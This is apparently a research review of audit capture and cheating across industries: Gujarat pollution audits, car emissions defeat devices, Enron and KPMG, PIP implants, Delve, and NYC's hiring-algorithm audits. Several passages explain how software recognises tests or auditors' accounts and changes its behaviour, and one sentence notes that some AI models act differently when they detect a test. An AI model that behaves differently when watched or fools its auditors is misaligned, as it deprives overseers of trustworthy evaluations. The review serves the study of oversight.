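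The chapter does not report how large the mismatches were or whether they favoured the plants, which were mostly bigger than those in the experiment. It therefore cannot show that auditors went back to inventing figures, but it does show that random assignment and a fixed fee were not enough to produce thorough audits, as one would expect if auditors no longer feared a second measurement.

Officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the Gujarat scheme, but as of 2019 neither state had adopted it, and plants there certified their own compliance. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued a national version, the Environment Audit Rules. Rule 13 requires "a random assignment method" for matching auditors to projects. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They make a new agency responsible for monitoring auditors' performance but do not set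 a rate of backchecks.

The rules also list, among an auditor's roles, audits assigned by the "project proponent", the company that runs the project. It is unclear how this fits with random assignment, and it could let companies choose their own auditors again. Auditors who disclose confidential information about a project commit professional misconduct. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the legal blog Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine auditors' credibility.

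### Vehicle inspections in New York

The Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditor. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined car inspections in New York State, where customers choose the inspector and the number of competitors varies. Private garages there carry out the emissions test that every car must pass. A driver wants a pass, and a garage that grants one may win years of repair work. The study analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 stations.

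Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Each additional competitor had less effect than the one before, but leniency kept increasing up to the sixth. Competition had its largest effect at the extremes, where it reduced the number of strict stations. Newly opened stations responded most strongly, probably because they had few customers and price restrictions kept them from attracting more by cutting prices. Stations whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less.

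This agrees with Bolton and colleagues' model of rating agencies and is evidence against the idea that competition alone keeps auditors honest. New York's system shows the kind of leniency that Clark and Hadfield want to prevent by having government supervise competing regulators.

Bennett and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the result arises because cars are cleaner in areas with many garages. They checked this by comparing two kinds of test. Cars built before 1996 go through a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can defeat with a temporary adjustment or by testing a different car ("clean piping"). From 2004, New York tested newer cars by reading the diagnostic computer on board. Competition had a larger effect on pass rates where the result was easiest to manipulate, as would happen if inspectors were lenient. It is not obvious why cleaner cars would produce that pattern.

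Several studies have found cheating on this scale. Bennett and colleagues cite three, from California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that inspectors passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. In a covert check in Salt Lake City in 2001, nearly 10% of stations openly tested one car in place of another.

Competition can also start a race among cheats when nobody is trying to catch them. Bennett and colleagues describe research on American liver-transplant centres that admitted patients to intensive care to make them appear sicker and so move them up the waiting list. Rival centres responded by doing the same. The overall effect on patients was negligible, because the exaggerations cancelled out and the organs went to much the same people as if every centre had been honest.

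### Auditors of factories in global supply chains

Clothing brands and other multinational companies pay auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified it under a respected labour standard. Locked exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers, conducted in 66 countries by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited that supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

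All the auditors worked for the same company, so the effect of who pays cannot be due to suppliers hiring a more lenient company. In that respect the study resembles the comparison within firms in Gujarat. The results on experience and training concern skill rather than money, since an inexperienced auditor may want to find problems but not know where to look. Managers told the researchers that auditors learn "tricks of the trade", such as how to detect child labour when the children are absent on the day of the audit. This is one of the few signs in these studies that auditors get better in response to concealment, and the improvement comes from experience and training, not new technology.

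The effect of a returning auditor is harder to interpret. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors tend to look where they looked before and become friendly with the managers. But the factory might also have fixed the problems found the first time. An earlier summary of the research, *Monitoring the Monitors* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2014), equated more reported violations with more stringent auditing. Without a second measurement of factory conditions, it is unclear whether a short list of violations reflects a lenient auditor or good conditions.

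### Rating agencies paid by issuers and by investors

Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison, because two agencies paid by different sides often rate the same company. Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings from an agency paid by issuers with ratings from one paid by investors. The ratings diverged more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Differences between the agencies' methods would not normally produce a gap that grows with the value of the client.

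Another study they cite, by Griffin and Tang (2011), compared two teams at a single agency. A more business-oriented team assigned the original ratings to complex debt investments, and a surveillance team monitored the investments after their release. The surveillance team's judgements were more accurate, and the difference in accuracy between the teams predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had the skill to produce better ratings than it sold. As in Gujarat, the quality of the work depended on which part of the business the employees served.

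Competition appears to have had the same effect on bond ratings as on car inspections. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn (2011), who found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market, and that investors received less accurate information as a result.

### What randomisation adds

The statistical studies all agree with the Gujarat experiment, but each could have another explanation. Suppose auditors find an average of four violations when the supplier pays and six when the buyer pays. Supplier-paid auditors might be overlooking two violations. Or well-run factories might be more willing to pay for an audit, in which case the auditors could be reporting accurately in both groups. Researchers can adjust for a factory's size, industry and country, but not for differences they have not measured.

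A lottery removes this problem. In Gujarat, the plants with reformed audits were on average much like the others before the experiment began, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the reform. The backchecks were just as important, because they let the researchers show that reformed auditors' reports of more pollution were closer to the truth.

| Evidence | What the researchers compared | Main explanation still open |
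|---|---|---|
| Gujarat plants | Randomly assigned audit arrangements, with backchecks | Any of the four parts could account for most of the effect |
| New York stations | Areas with more and fewer competitors | Cars may differ between areas in unmeasured ways |
| Supply-chain audits | Supplier-paid and buyer-paid audits | Suppliers that pay may run better factories |
| Credit ratings | Issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings of the same companies | The agencies may use different methods |

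The statistical studies have the advantage of covering whole markets over several years, including new firms entering and customers leaving, while the experiment covered two cities for two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade if backcheckers began to collude with auditors, and two years may be too short for that to happen. About 30% of plants in each group of the experiment also filed no audit report in a given year. The results on false compliance changed little when the researchers adjusted for this, but some of the dirtiest plants may have chosen to skip the audit.

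A permanent scheme might work better or worse than a trial. During the experiment, an auditor who lost its place in the reformed group could go back to selling cheap reports to ordinary plants. A statewide reform would remove that market, so an excluded auditor would lose more income. But auditors and plants would also have years to learn which backcheckers are friendly and which penalties the regulator rarely imposes.

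### From smokestacks to algorithms

In one respect, auditors of algorithms should be easier to check than auditors of factories. Pollution varies from day to day, so two honest auditors will often get different readings, but a hiring tool that has not changed should usually give the same recommendations for the same 400 applications. If the auditor has to keep its queries and the answers, and the vendor has to deposit a copy of the tool, a second auditor can rerun the test at little cost and would almost always catch an auditor who had made up the results.

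Cheating by the operator is a harder problem than cheating by the auditor. If the vendor's software recognises the auditor's test account, a backchecker who uses the same account gets the same doctored answers. The two results match, so an auditor paid for accuracy earns the bonus for a wrong result. To look clean, a factory must at least run its pollution-control equipment or reduce production while the inspector is there, whereas software can change its behaviour for a single query and change back for the next.

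A useful backcheck of an algorithm therefore has to use a different means of access from the original audit. If the backchecker finds a larger gap between men's and women's pass rates than the audit did, the result does not show whether the auditor lied or the vendor fooled the auditor. Paying auditors according to their accuracy would punish an honest auditor who trusted the test account. That seems unfair, but it gives auditors a reason to distrust any access that the operator controls. A deposited copy of the tool could help establish who was responsible.

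Making auditors honest may also give operators more reason to cheat. Under the ordinary arrangement in Gujarat, a plant could buy a favourable report for less than the cost of measuring its pollution, so it had little need to disguise its emissions. The auditors didn't need clever methods either, and the engineers exposed them with the same equipment and standard procedures. The auditors were captured, and there was no arms race. Once honest reports put the dirtiest plants at risk of closure, they had to clean up, hide their pollution or accept the risk. Many apparently cleaned up, since their emissions were still lower months after the auditors' last visits. A software vendor might choose to cheat instead if recognising a test account costs much less than building a fair tool, and a reform that ends capture could then start an arms race.

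Backchecks also need an agreed test. The Gujarat engineers knew which pollutants to measure, where to measure them and what the limits were. Someone auditing a hiring tool can choose a tiny sample or pool several jobs and still report the results accurately, and a second auditor who repeats the calculation will confirm them. The audit regime would have to set the sample size and the groups to compare before it could reward auditors for accuracy.

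A regulator could easily adapt one method from Gujarat by collecting the ratios from many hiring audits and checking whether they cluster just above 0.8, the pass mark under the American four-fifths rule. It could then send backcheckers to the audits in that cluster first. The cluster would not prove that auditors were lying, because vendors may honestly adjust their tools until they just pass, or do so by exploiting loopholes, like the firms in He's simulation. The method only works if somebody collects the reports in one place and publishes the exact figures, not just whether each tool passed.

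Random assignment may be harder to copy in AI auditing. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms that could audit any textile plant about equally well. An auditor of a complex AI system might need months to understand it, and few people have the skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors need time to learn about a client, as in financial auditing, assignments should last longer than a year. But in the supply-chain study, auditors who returned to the same supplier reported fewer violations, so a longer assignment may make an auditor better informed but also less critical.

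## Histories of cheating in car emissions, accounting and product certification

The Gujarat experiment lasted two years, which is too short to show whether operators and auditors keep adapting to each other. Older regulated industries have longer records, and four facts about each case help distinguish an arms race from capture: who cheated, who found out, what rule changed, and whether a new kind of cheating followed. Car emissions have the longest record, with more than fifty years of cheating and countermeasures.

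### Emissions tests before Volkswagen

American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, at mild temperatures and through a fixed pattern of speeds. Manufacturers knew the procedure in detail, and early defeat devices (hardware or software that weakens or switches off emissions controls in normal driving) reacted to conditions the test left out.

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and Toyota to stop using switches that disabled pollution controls in cold weather. Volkswagen paid $120,000 the same year for failing to disclose two temperature switches. General Motors later programmed its 1991–95 Cadillacs to burn a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning or heating was on, which fixed a stalling problem. The official test ran with both off, but on the road the cars emitted up to 10 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, nearly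 three times the limit. The company paid an $11 million fine in 1995 and recalled 470,000 cars, though it called the violation "a matter of interpretation".

In the biggest of these early cases, seven makers of diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo Trucks, settled with the EPA in October 1998. Their truck engines ran cleanly during the 20-minute laboratory test but emitted up to three times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides (NOx) in steady highway driving. The companies paid $83.4 million in fines and agreed to spend more than $1 billion on remedies.

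Regulators responded by testing more conditions. The EPA had already adopted extra laboratory tests for cars in 1996, covering high speeds, hard acceleration and air conditioning. The 1998 settlements set limits for trucks outside the laboratory cycle, and the engine makers paid West Virginia University to develop instruments that could measure exhaust on a moving truck. EPA engineers had built a similar system for cars, called ROVER, and its first results differed by 10–20% between road and laboratory. The agency shut the project down in 2001 and continued approving cars based on laboratory tests.

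### Volkswagen's test-recognition software

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, where the NOx limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre, about a quarter of the limit Europe introduced in 2009. The proven way to meet it, a system that injects urea into the exhaust, was expensive and too bulky for small cars. Volkswagen's alternative used too much fuel. Around 2006 the company decided to program the engine software to recognise an emissions test and limit emissions only during the test.

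Volkswagen put software that detected emissions tests in about 11 million cars worldwide, roughly 500,000 of them in the United States. According to the EPA, the software used the steering wheel's position, the wheel speeds, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Because it detected the test procedure as a whole, adding conditions to that procedure would not necessarily have exposed it. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, though nobody programs them to.

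The study that exposed Volkswagen's cheating was meant to show Europeans that diesels could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American models to pass and gave West Virginia University a $70,000 grant to test them. Researchers there, who had spent years measuring trucks on the road, drove two Volkswagens and a BMW around California with portable instruments in 2013. All three cars had passed the laboratory test, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

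The research group published the results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and offered a recall to update the software. California's regulator retested the updated cars in 2015 and still found too much NOx. It then repeatedly ran one section of the official laboratory cycle and found that emissions rose as the run went on. Volkswagen did not admit the deception until September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its models for the following year.

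In the meantime, the company had improved its cheating software to stop breakdowns, not to get round a new test. According to the facts it accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road and that this was wearing out parts. They refined the software's use of steering-wheel movements to recognise the laboratory more reliably, and dealers installed the update during servicing.

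Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle American civil claims, and in 2017 to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. By June 2020 the scandal had cost the company $33.3 billion worldwide. These figures give a rough idea of whether the penalties could have deterred the cheating. The two American sums total $19 billion, or $38,000 for each of the 500,000 cars. The remaining $14.3 billion, spread over 10.5 million other cars, is about $1,400 each. One estimate put the cost of complying at $800 to $3,000 per car. In the inspection game, a manufacturer that saved $3,000 per car would gain from cheating in the United States only if the chance of detection were below 8%. Elsewhere, it would have gained even if it was certain to be caught.

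### Tests on the open road

European officials were warned at least twice. In 2011 the European Commission's own research centre reported that diesels built to the latest standard emitted an average of 0.62 grams of NOx per kilometre on the road, more than three times the limit of 0.18. In 2013 it warned that modern cars could detect a laboratory test. The Commission and national governments could not agree on who should act. National authorities approved cars using tests that manufacturers arranged and paid for, and an approval in one member state was valid in all the others, so a manufacturer could choose which authority approved its cars.

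The Commission had been preparing an on-road test since 2011, and it became binding for new models in September 2017. In the test, a car carrying portable instruments drives for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, on country roads and on motorways. The NOx limit for diesels was by then 0.08 grams per kilometre, but the rules at first allowed 2.1 times as much on the road (0.168 grams), and later 1.43 times (0.114 grams). Since 2020, a separate regulation has required governments to check cars already on sale and allowed the Commission to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Roadside sensors in European cities have since recorded much lower NOx from the newer diesels than from those approved only in a laboratory.

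Volkswagen replaced the illegal software in its old cars with an update that Germany's vehicle authority approved. With the update, exhaust cleaning worked fully only between 15°C and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. Much of Europe is colder than 15°C for most of the year. The update contained a cruder version of the 1973 temperature switch. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this, too, was a defeat device, which the law allows only in narrow circumstances. Manufacturers say that such "thermal windows" protect the engine.

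The on-road measurements also led investigators to other companies. The EPA widened its tests after the Volkswagen case and in January 2017 accused Fiat Chrysler of hiding software in more than 100,000 diesel vehicles. The company settled for about $800 million in 2019 without admitting liability, and its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2022. A German newspaper reported that American investigators had found a function in Mercedes cars that switched off emissions control after 16 miles, the length of an official test. Mercedes's parent, Daimler, denied breaking the law and in 2020 agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the US government's claims. Swiss researchers found that an Opel Zafira met the emissions limit when only its front wheels turned, as on a test stand, but emitted two to four times as much when the rear wheels turned too. Opel denied using a defeat device,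 but Belgian journalists later found that it had been quietly changing the software in customers' cars during servicing.

Cummins, one of the seven companies in the 1998 settlement, agreed in December 2023 to pay a $1.675 billion penalty. The US government alleged that the company had fitted defeat devices to 630,000 pickup truck engines from model years 2013 to 2019, and undisclosed emissions software to 330,000 more. Cummins built some of those engines years after the Volkswagen scandal.

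In October 2025, a London court began hearing claims on behalf of about 1.6 million diesel owners against Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and the maker of Peugeots and Citroëns, all of which deny cheating. In January 2026, the US Justice Department announced it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic devices. That policy mainly helps people who modify cars after sale, but it lowers the expected penalty for one kind of emissions cheating.

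### How far emissions cheating escalated

Emissions cheating escalated between 1973 and 2015. Manufacturers moved from switches that responded to the weather to software that responded to speed, and then to software that recognised the whole test. Regulators added more laboratory cycles and eventually tested cars on the road. But both sides changed slowly, and manufacturers rarely developed a new trick in response to the latest test. Volkswagen cheated because the NOx limit had become too strict for its engines. Most of the devices discovered after 2015 were already in cars on the road by then, so they show regulators catching up and provide little evidence of how manufacturers reacted to on-road testing.

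Regulators also went long periods without using the methods they had. The EPA's ROVER device measured car emissions on the road more than a decade before West Virginia University's researchers did, so a determined EPA could have caught Volkswagen in the first year it sold the cheating cars.

Some later cheating was simpler than Volkswagen's. Hino, Toyota's truck-making subsidiary, agreed in January 2025 to plead guilty in the United States and pay more than $1.6 billion. It had altered some emissions results and invented others without running a test. The case closest to a direct response to a new test involved carbon dioxide. Europe introduced a new laboratory test in 2017 and planned to use the results to set each manufacturer's future reduction targets. In 2018 the European Commission's researchers found that manufacturers had declared emissions about 4.5% higher than they had measured,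 which would have made the later targets easier to meet. The Commission closed the loophole by using the measured figures.

### Enron's auditor and the inspectors who followed

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and inflated its profits through a network of partnerships. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. When one of the firm's technical experts objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account.

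Enron and Andersen both contributed to the deception. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld information about one partnership, which may well be true, but Andersen's own expert had seen enough to object. Investors betting against Enron's shares and financial journalists raised the first public doubts in 2001. That autumn Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by $586 million, and in December it went bankrupt. Meanwhile, Andersen staff had shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later, but by then Andersen had given up auditing.

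Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, large accounting firms inspected each other. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report. The Act replaced this arrangement with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and must publish the results. It inspects firms that audit at least 100 listed companies every year, and other firms every three years. The Act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It put a committee of the client's directors in charge of hiring the auditor, though the client still pays the auditor's fees.

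A new form of cheating followed, aimed at the inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG, which had done badly in inspections, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to examine. The lists came from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired and from one person who still worked there. KPMG staff then reviewed the files for those audits and revised some of them. KPMG reported the leak after an employee raised it internally, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Advance knowledge of the inspections was enough for KPMG to cheat, as it is for the platform in Burnat and Davidson's simulation that exaggerates only when no audit is due.

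### A sudden improvement in audit quality

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. The accounts themselves may still have been correct. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
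| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four's combined rate fell from 26% to 20% and then to 8%. It had been 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters, so the audits had been getting worse, or the inspectors stricter, before the rate began to fall.

EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, describes the falling rates as meaningful progress in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, is more suspicious. It calculates that the chance of a fall from 20% to 8% by luck alone is about 1 in 14,000, and that continuing the earlier trend would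 have given a rate of 14–17%. It also finds the reports' dates odd, because the board had dated all four on the same day a year earlier. This time it dated two 21 May 2026, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. The article suggests that firms may have persuaded the board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) above it, to remove some findings, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

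The calculation rules out luck, but not a change in which audits the inspectors chose. Ho and Flook note that the PCAOB selects most audits by risk and only some at random, so a change in how it judges risk could change the rate even if the work stayed the same. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors still faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75%. This is some evidence against a general loss of rigour, but it does not rule out the special treatment of the largest firms suspected in the blog.

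The PCAOB became weaker over this period. The House voted in 2025 to abolish it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced most of its board. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). The 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the approved 2025 budget, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the 2026 Budget*. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and penalties halved to about $17.6 million.

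According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), Logothetis also wants inspectors to use the firms' internal assessments to identify risky audits, which he says could allow more inspections. It would also let the firms influence which audits are inspected. KPMG once made considerable efforts to find out which audits inspectors would choose.

A second inspection of the same files could show whether the low figure is due to good auditing or lenient inspection, but the law keeps the draft findings secret. According to the blog, the firms may show the draft findings to their clients' audit committees, and Congress could probably demand them.

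### Breast implants with the wrong filling

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women in 65 countries had them. Under European law, PIP needed approval of its quality system from a "notified body", a private certifier that the manufacturer chooses and pays. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company.

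TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or ordered a test of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the inspectors, which was easy and needed no technology because the staff knew when the visits would be. Comparing PIP's invoices with its output might have shown that it was buying too little approved gel.

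Surgeons exposed the problem by reporting that an unusually high number of implants were rupturing. The French regulator inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the unapproved silicone. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

Courts have disagreed about how far TÜV Rheinland was at fault. The company argued that PIP had deceived it and that its job was to check documents and procedures, not implants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to act on any evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Nobody has shown that it knew about the silicone. The case is an example of an auditor whose contract and rules allowed it not to inspect the product.

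In 2013 the European Commission recommended that certifiers make an unannounced visit at least every three years. The binding rule, in a 2017 regulation that has applied since 2021, requires a visit at least every five years and a test of sample devices. It also limits how long the same lead auditor can keep auditing a manufacturer. A company that used the wrong gel for ten years would now face at least one surprise visit and a laboratory test, which would probably have caught PIP. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier. No comparable fraud by an implant maker has come to light under the new rule, which could mean that the visits deter fraud or fail to detect it.

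### The allegations against Delve

Technology companies often need a "SOC 2" report before a large customer will trust them with data. An accountant examines the company's controls for protecting the data and reports on whether they work. Delve, an American startup founded in 2023, sold software that it said could prepare a company for certification in days using AI. Investors valued Delve at $300 million in 2025.

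In March 2026 an anonymous author published a long post accusing Delve of fraud. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, describes the author as a former client. Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal*, for the business magazine *Inc.*, that the post alleges Delve produced near-identical audit reports for hundreds of clients, fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and relied on firms in India that approved reports without proper checks. The anonymous author says the investigation began in December 2025, when somebody emailed clients a spreadsheet of leaked reports.

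Delve denies this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. The company says that it does not issue reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own conclusions, and that similar wording is normal because clients follow the same standards. It describes its ready-made board minutes as templates for clients to edit. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, later blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign. He also apologised to customers and said that Delve had grown too fast and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company offered free repeat audits and removed some firms from its network of auditors.

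The accusations come from an anonymous source, and Sherry mentions speculation that a competitor was involved. One client, Wispr Flow, reviewed its own security afterwards and found gaps "between policy and implementation". These gaps suggest its compliance was weaker than it should have been, but do not show that anyone faked a report. The Tech reports that Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

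The weakness in this market was already known. A month before the post appeared, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described software vendors that promise reports within weeks or even hours and refer clients to small accounting firms, which sign large numbers of these reports. An auditor at a rival firm, who did not name any vendor, said that any five of the reports were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Because the accounting firm depends on the vendor for referrals, it could lose many clients at once over a slow or critical examination, whereas an ordinary auditor would lose only one.

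The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has told the reviewers who check accounting firms to look at several SOC 2 reports together, often about five, and compare their wording, risk assessments and sample sizes. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewing only one can miss material repeated across reports. This check is sensible and takes little effort, but it may not work for long, because a language model could reword each report in seconds. Reviewers could still ask to see the evidence behind the tests, which is harder to invent convincingly for hundreds of companies.

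### Where methods escalated and where nobody looked

| History | Who cheated | Who found out | What changed | New cheating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US truck engines, to 1998 | Operators | Regulator | Limits beyond the laboratory cycle, road measurement | Yes, including by Cummins |
| Volkswagen | Operator | University researchers, then regulators | On-road tests, checks on cars in use | Thermal window in the approved repair |
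| Enron and Andersen | Both | Investors and journalists | Public inspector of auditors | KPMG obtained the inspection lists |
| PIP | Operator, with an auditor that did not look | Surgeons, then regulator | Unannounced visits, sample tests | None known |
| Delve (allegations, which it denies) | Vendor and some auditors | Anonymous author | Comparison of several reports | Too early to know |

Cheating methods improved over several rounds only in car emissions, where a public authority ran or supervised a demanding test and had no financial reason to let manufacturers pass. In the other industries, the client chose and paid the auditor, and simple deceptions lasted for years. The KPMG case fits this pattern, since KPMG's clients had never needed to steal an inspection list from it, but KPMG had something to gain from cheating once it faced an inspector it did not pay.

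Outsiders also detected much of the cheating. The West Virginia researchers, Enron's critics and the French surgeons had no duty to audit anyone. Regulators became better at finding cheats themselves after learning from a scandal how to look, as the EPA did with Fiat Chrysler.

These histories are a biased sample because they include only cheating that was discovered. Andersen's collapse gave economists an unusual chance to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the inherited accounts closely. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales compared the frauds that emerged at these companies with those at companies that had kept their auditors. They estimated that only about a third of corporate fraud is normally detected, and that one in ten large American listed companies commits securities fraud in a given year. The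 detected share would be lower if the new auditors also missed some fraud.

The bias probably also affects the comparison between industries. Anyone with a portable instrument can check a car, so emissions cheats are usually discovered eventually, leaving a visible sequence of tricks and fixes. Lenient certification is never discovered if the product is sound, and if the product is bad, it may be discovered only when people get hurt. Capture is therefore probably more common, relative to arms races, than a list of famous scandals suggests.

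## Audits of algorithms in use: hiring tools, advertising and social media

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing the first law that requires audits of hiring algorithms. The largest online platforms published the first yearly audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act in late 2024. Regulators and academics had already been trying to check Facebook with data that the company supplied. Hardly any of these audits came with backchecks like those in Gujarat, so it is often unclear whether a good result is true. In several cases, though, the result can be compared with leaked documents or a later official investigation.

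### What New York City's hiring law measures

Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. These duties fall on the employer, not on the vendor that built the tool. The auditor must not have helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the client chooses and pays the auditor.

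The auditor's main task is to divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio, which the city calls the impact ratio. The auditor calculates it for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75 can publish that figure and keep using the tool.

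Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, the city's rules require auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone tested, which can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each are above the median. An honest auditor who followed the rules would publish an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and these are 180 men and 20 women, then 2% of the women and 18% of the men get an interview, a ratio of about 0.11.

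According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect, and they allow an audit to leave out particular periods of historical data if the summary discloses the omission. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe software that their auditing firm built for the law, and list the choice of metrics and the reliability of the data among the problems they ran into.

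### How employers stay outside the law

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer whose recruiters give the score no more weight than the résumé and the interview. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and do not have to publish that decision or defend it in advance.

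In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues examined how employers used this freedom. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3%) had posted the notice for candidates. The researchers could not say how many of the other 373 had broken the law, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer had no automated tool, decided that its tool was out of scope, or ignored the law. They call this condition "null compliance".

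Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers could also have produced this pattern by choosing what to publish. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 60 get ratios above 0.8. The other 40 don't publish theirs, on the grounds that a human makes their hiring decisions. The public then sees 60 good results and no bad ones, even though every published audit is honest. Issuers in the credit-rating model do much the same when they publish the good rating and drop the rest.

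In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law and concluded that it had not established an effective audit regime. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool, and auditors had trouble getting data. Interviewees also disagreed so widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor that the researchers identified four auditor roles. The interviews explain why the regime was weak, but 16 are too few to show how common each problem was.

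Employers may also find it safer not to publish. Publishing a ratio of 0.75 doesn't violate Local Law 144, but a rejected candidate's lawyer could use it in a discrimination case. An employer that doesn't publish will be fined only if somebody notices. The fines are up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost more than half a million dollars.

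Until now that has been unlikely. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the responsible city department had found one instance of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff, in effect backchecking the department, found 17. These are potential violations, because the Comptroller's staff were as uncertain about the law's scope as everyone else.

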